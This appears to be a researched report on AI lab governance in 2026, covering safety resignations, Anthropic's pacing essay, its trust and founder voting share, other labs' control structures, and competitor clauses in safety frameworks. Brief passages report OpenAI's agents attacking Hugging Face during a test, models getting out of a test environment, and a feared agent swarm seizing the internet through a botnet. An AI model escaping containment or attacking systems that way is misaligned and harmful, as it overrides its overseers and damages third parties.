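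Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of this warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

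Neither man endorsed everything Coxon said. Hubinger thought that Anthropic was trying its best and that the risk from current models was low, and Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself. Their statements still matter more than another resignation would have, because both still worked at Anthropic. They had access to its current work and spoke without the freedom of a former employee. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

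Coxon's posts also reached far more people than earlier warnings. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation post received. View counts measure attention and are little evidence of whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same since 2023. He suggests that the public was more willing to listen in 2026, partly because opposition to data centres had grown, and that a post can spread because it is already spreading.

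Politicians reacted to Coxon's post within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. But Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on legislation to pause AI development, so the post at most won him allies.

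### Was Amodei answering Coxon?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Coxon's resignation was not one of the two things he said had convinced him.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

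Amodei knew about the resignation. paddo quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The public pressure may well have affected when he published the essay or how strongly he worded it. But Anthropic had already called for a slowdown or suspension in early June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), and Amodei had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. Because Amodei had taken a public position on the question weeks before, Coxon cannot have changed his mind about it.

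In the essay, Anthropic did make a new safety commitment, promising to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. He also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion there "in recent weeks" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), which again suggests that the talks had started before Coxon's post.

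Coxon had asked for more than this. Evaluators can tell the public that a laboratory is taking a dangerous step, but Amodei did not give them the power to stop it. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, and he left limits on the speed of progress to later agreements between companies and governments. Anthropic did not restore the pause pledge it had dropped in February.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei's comparison of the evaluators with officials who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf is right that no such penalties back the evaluators, but evaluators with good access could still make it much easier for a government to write rules later, because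 officials would know what there was to regulate.

There is some evidence of outside access since then. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted part of the assessment. A single assessment is less than a permanent team inside the company, but it gave the public an outside estimate of the first danger Amodei had described.

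By early December, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to be one of the principles in legislation, rather than only a voluntary promise, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic in early October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety team's work on transparency. According to iFanr, he also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches.

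Robinson agreed with other former colleagues that the companies were far too careless, but his main complaint was more fundamental than the wording of those safeguards, particular rules or new laws. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing what went wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

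He wanted laboratories to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. The comparison is useful for failures like OpenAI's in July, when its models got out of a test environment. It is less clear how to apply it to the models themselves, because engineers know fairly well how a reactor can fail, while AI researchers still discover many of their systems' abilities by testing them.

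OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reported that these measures were in progress. They were probably a response to the summer's incidents, and Robinson's resignation gave the company an occasion to list them. In the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests, which is some evidence that its procedures could still stop a product. There is no evidence that Robinson's essay caused the decision.

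Another dispute made it harder to judge how safe it was to object from inside. Just before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Achiam, by then a former employee, argued that no one could tell whether the dismissals were justified until OpenAI explained what type of information was involved. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between this dispute and Robinson. Still, employees who can't tell a leak from a legitimate warning may decide to say nothing.

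Robinson also faced suspicion about money, which Kokotajlo had largely avoided. iFanr quotes online commenters who wanted every AI employee who resigns for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge what the person gave up, though a critic's wealth doesn't determine whether they are right about a safety failure.

### Contract terms and calls to slow down

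The demands with the clearest results concerned contracts.

| Demand | Could outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End OpenAI's non-disparagement clause and threat to vested equity | Yes, from the documents | OpenAI released most former staff six days after the first Vox article |
| End similar clauses at Anthropic | Mostly | Anthropic began removing them nine days after OpenAI's release |
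| Give long-term safety research the promised computing power | Only with internal figures | OpenAI closed the team and restated the pledge more loosely |
| Protect employees who warn the public | Yes, from policies and laws | SB 53 protects some reports to officials and managers |
| Slow down through government action or coordination | Partly | Amodei and Altman agreed in principle and promised outside evaluators |
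| Make OpenAI's culture more careful | With difficulty | OpenAI listed improvements already under way |

A contract term is easy to check, so OpenAI could not say it agreed with its critics about the clause and keep using it. But Amodei could agree with most of what Coxon said and continue to build more capable models, because the two men had no shared test for whether development was slow enough.

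A demand's cost to the company matters at least as much as how easily outsiders can check it. OpenAI had never used its power to cancel vested equity, so it lost no revenue by giving that power up, and keeping it would have frightened recruits and invited lawsuits. Delaying a leading model by three months might cost billions of dollars and lose customers to a competitor. If a protester had demanded that delay and specified a date, compliance would have been easy to check, but the company would probably still have refused.

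The Superalignment pledge shows that putting a number in a promise is not enough to let outsiders check it. Leike knew his team was short of chips, but outsiders could not measure the shortage, and OpenAI had never settled what the 20% meant. A pledge to publish the team's share of computing power every quarter would have been much harder to abandon quietly, though it would have been less impressive in 2023.

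A company can meet every narrow demand and remain dangerous. Releasing former employees from a contract made later criticism easier, but it did not make OpenAI's models safer, and criticism is valuable only if someone acts on it. Coxon and Robinson could both criticize their former employers as soon as they left, but they were describing the same race that Leike had complained about two years earlier.

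Some of the broad demands could be split into parts that can be checked. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants might become a rule that no model gets internet access during a dangerous test until two independent barriers have passed inspection. Coxon's call for a coordinated slowdown might become a minimum interval between major training runs. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The embedded evaluators are the first part of the September proposals that outsiders can check this way, by asking who the evaluators are, what they have seen and whether the company let them publish it.

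## How did founders of later labs arrange control after seeing these disputes?

Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati had been senior figures at OpenAI, and Elon Musk had paid for much of its early work, so each knew how much can depend on who controls a lab. Amodei's company, Anthropic, gave most of its board seats to a trust and later gave most shareholder votes to its founders. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence promised to build only one product. Murati can reportedly outvote the rest of her board at Thinking Machines Lab. Musk's xAI began with a legal duty to the public and dropped it a little over a year later.

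### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, so the trust was not a response to his dismissal. The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no financial value and no vote on ordinary shareholder business but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

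Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain its legal design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust, so the trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of looking after particular beneficiaries. If an ordinary trust holds a house for two children, the children can sue a trustee who neglects it. Humanity can't sue, so the agreement allows Anthropic and groups of its larger, long-standing shareholders to enforce the trust. But the trust is supposed to restrain Anthropic and these shareholders, so they have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient.

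Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees now serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They also get advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the example of a plan to transfer a sufficiently capable model.

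The share filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could not stop the release themselves. They could only choose directors who might, and replace directors who didn't.

In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and an empty seat. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the four has made a career in AI safety research, though Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for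 good governance rather than for AI safety.

### A board vote with an empty seat

Suppose Anthropic's directors are deciding whether to delay a model by three months. The four elected by the trust want the delay, and the three elected by shareholders want to release the model now. The delay passes four to three. If one of the trust's four directors changes sides, Anthropic releases the model, and the trustees can only replace that director afterwards.

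The trust also loses its majority if it leaves a seat empty, which happened in 2026. On 14 April Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, in a statement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops described the board. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the company's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. In the example above, Dario Amodei would have decided whether to delay the model.

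The trust was therefore entitled to a majority for those five months but did not have one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic caused the delay, and it affected no known vote. Still, it was an avoidable weakness while the company was preparing to sell shares and rewrite the rules on who controls it.

### Seven founders and one share

Until 2026 Anthropic's founders had no extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2% of the company. The October filing created a single Class F share with special voting power. It works as follows:

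1. A company called the Founder LLC holds the share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.
2. The share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute it.
3. A majority of the members decides how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can do it.
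4. If there is no majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A shares, the kind that the public can buy.
5. The share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

Anthropic's seven founders have 50.1% of the general vote but own a much smaller part of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder would own about 1.4% of the company, and the seven together about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, after which they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

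Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic publish its safety tests a month before every release, and the founders vote four to three against it. The Founder LLC must then cast all its votes, 50.1% of the total, against the proposal, which fails even if every Class A share supports it. Four founders who together own less than 6% of the company would have outvoted the other three founders and all the other shareholders. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A buyers cannot change such results "regardless of how they vote".

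### What happens if the founders fall out

Seven members can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless one abstains, but six can. If one founder has left, the remaining six split three to three on a proposal, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour, the founders' 50.1% of the total vote is divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. That gives about 35.1% for and 15.0% against. The Class A shares add 34.9% for and 15.0% against, so the proposal passes with 70%, as it would if the founders' share did not exist.

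The rule gives outside investors the decision when the founders disagree most. This is strange for a share meant to keep investors from controlling the company, but it gives the founders a good reason to settle their quarrels privately. The rule also helps dissenters as the group shrinks. Three dissenters can do nothing against a united four, but if one of the four leaves and is not replaced, the three can send the question to the public shareholders.

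The filing also covers a complete break-up. A founder can lose membership by resigning from Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). "Too many" seems to mean nearly all, since Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98% and keep a say. The remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the November offering price.

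If five founders left without successors, the 90 days would begin. Afterwards, the Class A shareholders would decide all general business and elect three directors, while the trust would still elect the other four. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders could then no longer replace all of their directors at one meeting. The court allowed craigslist to keep this type of defence in *eBay v. Newmark*.

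But the share may not lapse even if most of the founders leave. Each founder can name a confidential, ranked list of successors, and according to Reuters, successors count towards the minimum of three. Shareholders could therefore end up under the control of people they had never heard of, chosen by founders who had left years earlier. The filing justifies the arrangement by describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which might not be true of their successors.

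### The founder left out

Ben Mann left OpenAI with the group that started Anthropic, where he has worked since January 2021, but he is not a member of the Founder LLC. According to a footnote in the filing, he is "often referred to as a co-founder" and will have no part in deciding how the Class F share is voted (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

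Anthropic told the San Francisco Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that calling him a co-founder was still fair. The company had been inconsistent about this for years. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders in 2024, and a company video that December featured seven, but in October 2026 an announcement about its Singapore office called Mann a co-founder. There is no public evidence that he was left out because of a disagreement over safety. His case shows that Anthropic had to decide who counted as a founder, which became very important once founders had half the votes.

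### Why the founders wanted extra votes

The timing suggests that the planned stock-market listing prompted Anthropic's supervoting shares. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the shares were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Seeking approval puts the founders in a stronger legal position than Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who imposed their defences on a shareholder that had never agreed to them.

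Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Buyers had been warned that they would have almost no say, but this evidently did not deter many of them, since they paid a third more than the offer price.

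Neither the filing's case for the founders' share nor the lawyers' account of the trust cites a dispute at OpenAI. Morley and colleagues give more general reasons for the trust: AI may soon be immensely powerful, laws do not yet restrain it as they do other powerful technologies, and a laboratory can lead on safety only if it also succeeds commercially. Amodei has said that he left OpenAI because he didn't trust its leaders, so the experience probably made him care more about who controls a laboratory. That is an inference from his career, however, and the founders had an obvious reason to want extra votes in 2026 even without any quarrel at OpenAI.

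### Could Anthropic's board dismiss Amodei?

The founders' share doesn't protect Amodei from a dismissal like Altman's. A board normally hires and fires the chief executive, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. If all four of the trust's seats are filled, those directors can dismiss Amodei without any shareholder's support. He would probably remain a director, because the founders have the votes to decide who holds his seat.

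If Anthropic dismissed a founder, the dismissal might not last. Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 because staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, which had no vote on OpenAI's board, offered to hire them. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without votes, but both sell computing power and could make a similar offer. A dismissed Anthropic founder might also be able to overrule the trust, and Altman had no comparable option at OpenAI.

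Morley and colleagues describe a failsafe that lets a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. Fortune (2026) calls the power to terminate the trust a "kill switch" in an article about an academic paper that is otherwise more favorable to Anthropic's design than to OpenAI's. In early October, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate and assumed it was in the trust agreement, which the company had not published.

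The founders' Class F share could change who can use this power. If the required majority were 75% and the share counted as it does in general votes, the other shareholders could not reach it alone, because they have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders, with 50.1%, would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. Investors could then use the power, which the lawyers presented as protection for them, only with the founders' support.

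The actual rules may be different, because the filing also creates Class E shares, which let employees vote on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote in such a dispute, whereas OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave. That vote might restrain the founders, because they would have to persuade staff that the trustees were wrong, but it would do so much less in a crisis like OpenAI's, when nearly all the staff supported the chief executive.

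### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever helped to dismiss Altman and then lost his own board seat. His next company, Safe Superintelligence, relies on having only one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, rather than on an elaborate system of control. When he and his co-founders announced the company in June 2024, they said that this focus would protect it from commercial pressure and the distraction of product cycles.

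The idea behind Sutskever's company is a plausible answer to Jan Leike's complaint, made a month earlier, that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, though the announcement did not mention Leike or OpenAI. The company has disclosed very little about its board or who holds its votes, so outsiders can't tell who could stop Sutskever if he decided to release something dangerous.

Having no product shields the company from pressure from customers but makes it more dependent on investors. The roughly $8 billion it has raised would last eight years if it spent $1 billion a year on computing and staff, but only two years at $4 billion a year. It would then have to raise more, start selling something or close, and its investors would strongly influence that choice.

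The plan has already become less firm. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he might release AI more gradually, partly because development could take a long time and partly because the public needed to see what powerful AI could do. Those are reasonable grounds, and gradual release may even be safer, but no public mechanism required him to justify the change to anyone. Competitors have also put pressure on the company. After Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy it in 2025, Meta hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

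### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati served as Altman's interim replacement during OpenAI's 2023 crisis and then supported his return. She later founded Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation. Press reports in 2025 described an unusual board rule that gives her one more vote than the number of other directors.

Murati has one more vote on her company's board than all the other directors combined, so she wins even if they all oppose her. On a board of five, for example, she has five votes and the others have four. The board can advise her as chief executive but can't dismiss her. This is the clearest contrast with OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive in 2023. Murati has not publicly cited that dismissal as the reason for the rule. Investors accepted the rule when they put about $2 billion into the company in July 2025, before it had released a product.

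Murati kept control of the company, but her voting power did not hold the founding team together. In January 2026 the company parted with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer and a co-founder. OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him and two other early members, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Press accounts of the split mostly concerned leadership and the company's direction, not safety.

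Murati has since complained that AI has too few structural checks, but if the reports of her voting rights are correct and still current, her own board has almost no check on her. Her control would be as secure if she abandoned the company's purpose as if she defended it, though she could argue that a young company needs one person to protect that purpose from investors.

### xAI

Musk has blamed OpenAI more directly than any other founder has for his decision to start a competitor. In April 2023 he told Fox News that OpenAI had become closed, profit-seeking and too close to Microsoft, and that he would create an alternative. He had incorporated xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation the month before.

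CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its duty to humanity. xAI did not announce the change at the time. The change makes it hard to believe that Musk considered a legal public purpose essential to building AI safely. It does not show that his case against OpenAI was wrong, since a charity that has accepted donations has different obligations from a company that never claimed to be one.

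xAI is also a useful warning about the benefit corporation itself. Its founder could remove the commitment quickly, and most people learned about it more than a year later. The company has since become part of SpaceX, whose own listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan. xAI's eleven other co-founders had reportedly all left by then, so none of them was there to object from inside.

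### Which of them publish a safety framework?

| Laboratory | Who has the last word | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust on most directors, the founders on most shareholder votes | Yes, since September 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not disclosed | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, reportedly | None known |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Yes, a draft in February 2025 and a full version that August |

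Thinking Machines has promised to prevent misuse of its models and share safety methods, but the promise does not specify which safeguards would apply to which dangerous capabilities. Safe Superintelligence may not have to publish anything for years, because the revenue threshold in California's law exempts a lab that sells nothing, however capable its unreleased model is.

A lab's legal form doesn't reliably indicate whether it has a safety framework. xAI published one after giving up its status as a benefit corporation, while Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation and isn't known to have one. The deadline set by the Paris summit seems to explain xAI's framework better than its legal structure does.

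### Does founder control protect a mission?

The best argument for founder control is that investors in a listed lab can lose billions of dollars when it delays a product. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It says there that it chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Shareholders who could replace the board might have stopped decisions like these, although Anthropic made them before its founders had extra votes.

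Founder control does not remove the founders' own financial interests. If a three-month delay cut Anthropic's share price by 5% from $83, each founder's 240 million shares would lose about $1 billion in value. Giving away 80% of the shares would reduce the personal loss to about $200 million, which is one good reason for the pledge. The founders may also want to stay ahead of competitors for reasons that have little to do with money. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its shares were not publicly traded until nine months later, so public shareholders cannot have forced that decision.

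Outside shareholders sometimes push for safety rather than speed. The same Reuters report gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes. Shareholder activists raised child safety at its annual meetings for years, but the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety. If the activists had been able to win a vote, Meta might have acted sooner. At Anthropic, a similar proposal about dangerous models would fail if four founders opposed it.

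Investors have little financial reason to insist on such votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show that founder control improves a business, because founders of the most promising companies may be in the best position to demand extra votes. They are even weaker evidence about safety, because a shareholder's return leaves out most of the harm a company does to other people.

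Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors because the trust controls most of the board. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. She also chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister. But the board also has a committee on safety and risk. Its two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were both directors appointed by the trust.

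The listing did add one outside check. It lowered the stake shareholders need to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each. Many pension funds and some individuals could hold that much, and the founders can't use their votes to block a lawsuit. Such a case would be hard to win, but it could force the company to disclose how it made a decision.

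Of these four labs, only Anthropic is known to have given people other than its founders the power to choose most of the board. That makes its design the strongest, although the trustees have never publicly used this power against the founders. Anthropic could easily make the design more credible by publishing the trust agreement, setting a deadline for filling empty trust seats, and guaranteeing that the chief executive cannot break a tie caused only by a vacant trust seat.

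## Has rivalry between former colleagues weakened their safety promises?

Anthropic's trust and its founders' special share protect the company's leaders from investors, but not from competitors such as OpenAI, where most of those founders used to work. Between 2024 and 2026, both companies rewrote their safety frameworks so that their promises depended partly on what other labs did.

### How a competitor makes a pause expensive

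Competition from former colleagues can give a lab's managers a reason to promise to pause only if their competitors pause too. Suppose a lab earns $2 billion a month and delays its next model by three months to fix a dangerous flaw. If no other company has a comparable model, its customers will probably wait. But if former researchers have built one and a fifth of the customers switch to it for a year, the delay costs the lab $4.8 billion in lost sales. The delay also achieves less, because the competitor may release a model with the same flaw in the meantime.

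Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race, so an agreement they could verify and enforce would solve the problem.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, doubted that the labs would all rather slow down together than race. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. If those companies would rather race, they have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, and only governments could hold them back.

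### Two competitor clauses

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it. The 2023 trial version had no such exception.

To use the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions:

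- It judges that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement summarized the clause in one sentence about possibly adjusting its requirements, which drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. The full clause is stricter, but it still lets a careless company lower the standard for others. If safeguards were scored out of 100, and OpenAI required 80 but a competitor released a similar model at 40, OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be the more protective of the two. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep undercutting each other, but a third company with no such rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards.

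The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness. If five labs each conclude that their own model adds little to an existing danger, all five may relax their safeguards, and the combined increase in risk could be large.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's releases even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When an internal advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk from other companies' models and how well those companies safeguard them. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

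Anthropic adopted a competitor clause before OpenAI did, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz quotes the clause in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate, but it did not promise to remain safer than that developer.

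METR, the nonprofit that helped develop such policies, suggested a similar exception in 2023, so the idea was part of the original plan. Anthropic's first policy, however, allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Neither company is known to have used its competitor clause.

### What Anthropic rewrote in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of the policy, which made its competitor clause largely unnecessary.

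| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No automatic pause |
| Competitors are less careful | Anthropic could relax its safeguards once a competitor was at or near the threshold | Anthropic separates what it will do "regardless of what others do" from what it recommends for the whole industry |
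| Future safeguards | Requirements for each level of capability | Published targets "rather than being hard commitments" |

The difference matters most when Anthropic is ahead. Suppose it builds a model with a dangerous ability in March, before its safeguards are ready, and its nearest competitor will reach the same point in September. Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic would have had to hold back until its safeguards were ready or the competitor was about to catch up without similar safeguards. Under version 3, it can go first if it is willing to defend the decision.

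One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Its remaining reason was that it might be unable to meet, on its own, its requirements for more advanced models. It cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

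Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke more directly about competition, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the best evidence that rivalry weakened the promise, because it comes from someone who helped run the company. Uncertain tests would also be a problem for a lab with no rivals, but it could more easily wait for better ones.

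Version 3 also added three kinds of disclosure. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. One goal is to find a way of attacking its own systems that works better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report on its models' abilities, the threats they pose and its safeguards. In some circumstances, outside experts with access to all or nearly all of a report must review it publicly. Anthropic's models did not require such a review when the policy came out, but the company was already running trials of these reviews.

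### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and he thought the new policy was an improvement rather than a regrettable necessity. He argued that the threat of a pause had distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to pause for years, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

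He also expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thought goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. As an example, he cited Anthropic's screening for help with chemical and biological weapons, which many teams had worked to improve because the policy required it.

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should be honest if it did not intend to keep the promise. But he argued that Anthropic had made a promise, even though it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. In an earlier online discussion, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. These assurances helped Anthropic answer its critics and attract people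 who cared about safety.

Mowshowitz also expected the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. A laboratory that can excuse any step by pointing to a worse competitor will nearly always find such a competitor.

Karnofsky argues persuasively that the old rule created a distorting pressure, but it did so because breaking it would have had serious consequences. The new goals rely mainly on embarrassment, which is a weaker deterrent when missing a goal would save billions of dollars. The risk reports could make up for some of this if reviewers criticise them publicly and customers or governments respond.

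Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic did pause some training for several weeks that summer, but in response to security incidents, not because a threshold in its policy required it.

### The Pentagon turns to OpenAI

In the week that version 3 appeared, Anthropic and the Defense Department were in a dispute over how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and on 26 February Amodei refused to drop them. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That night Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the military's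 classified networks.

Anthropic's refusal was less effective because the department could get a comparable model from a willing competitor within hours. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but critics objected that these relied heavily on existing law. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days OpenAI amended it to rule out the intentional surveillance of Americans more explicitly, but did much less about autonomous weapons.

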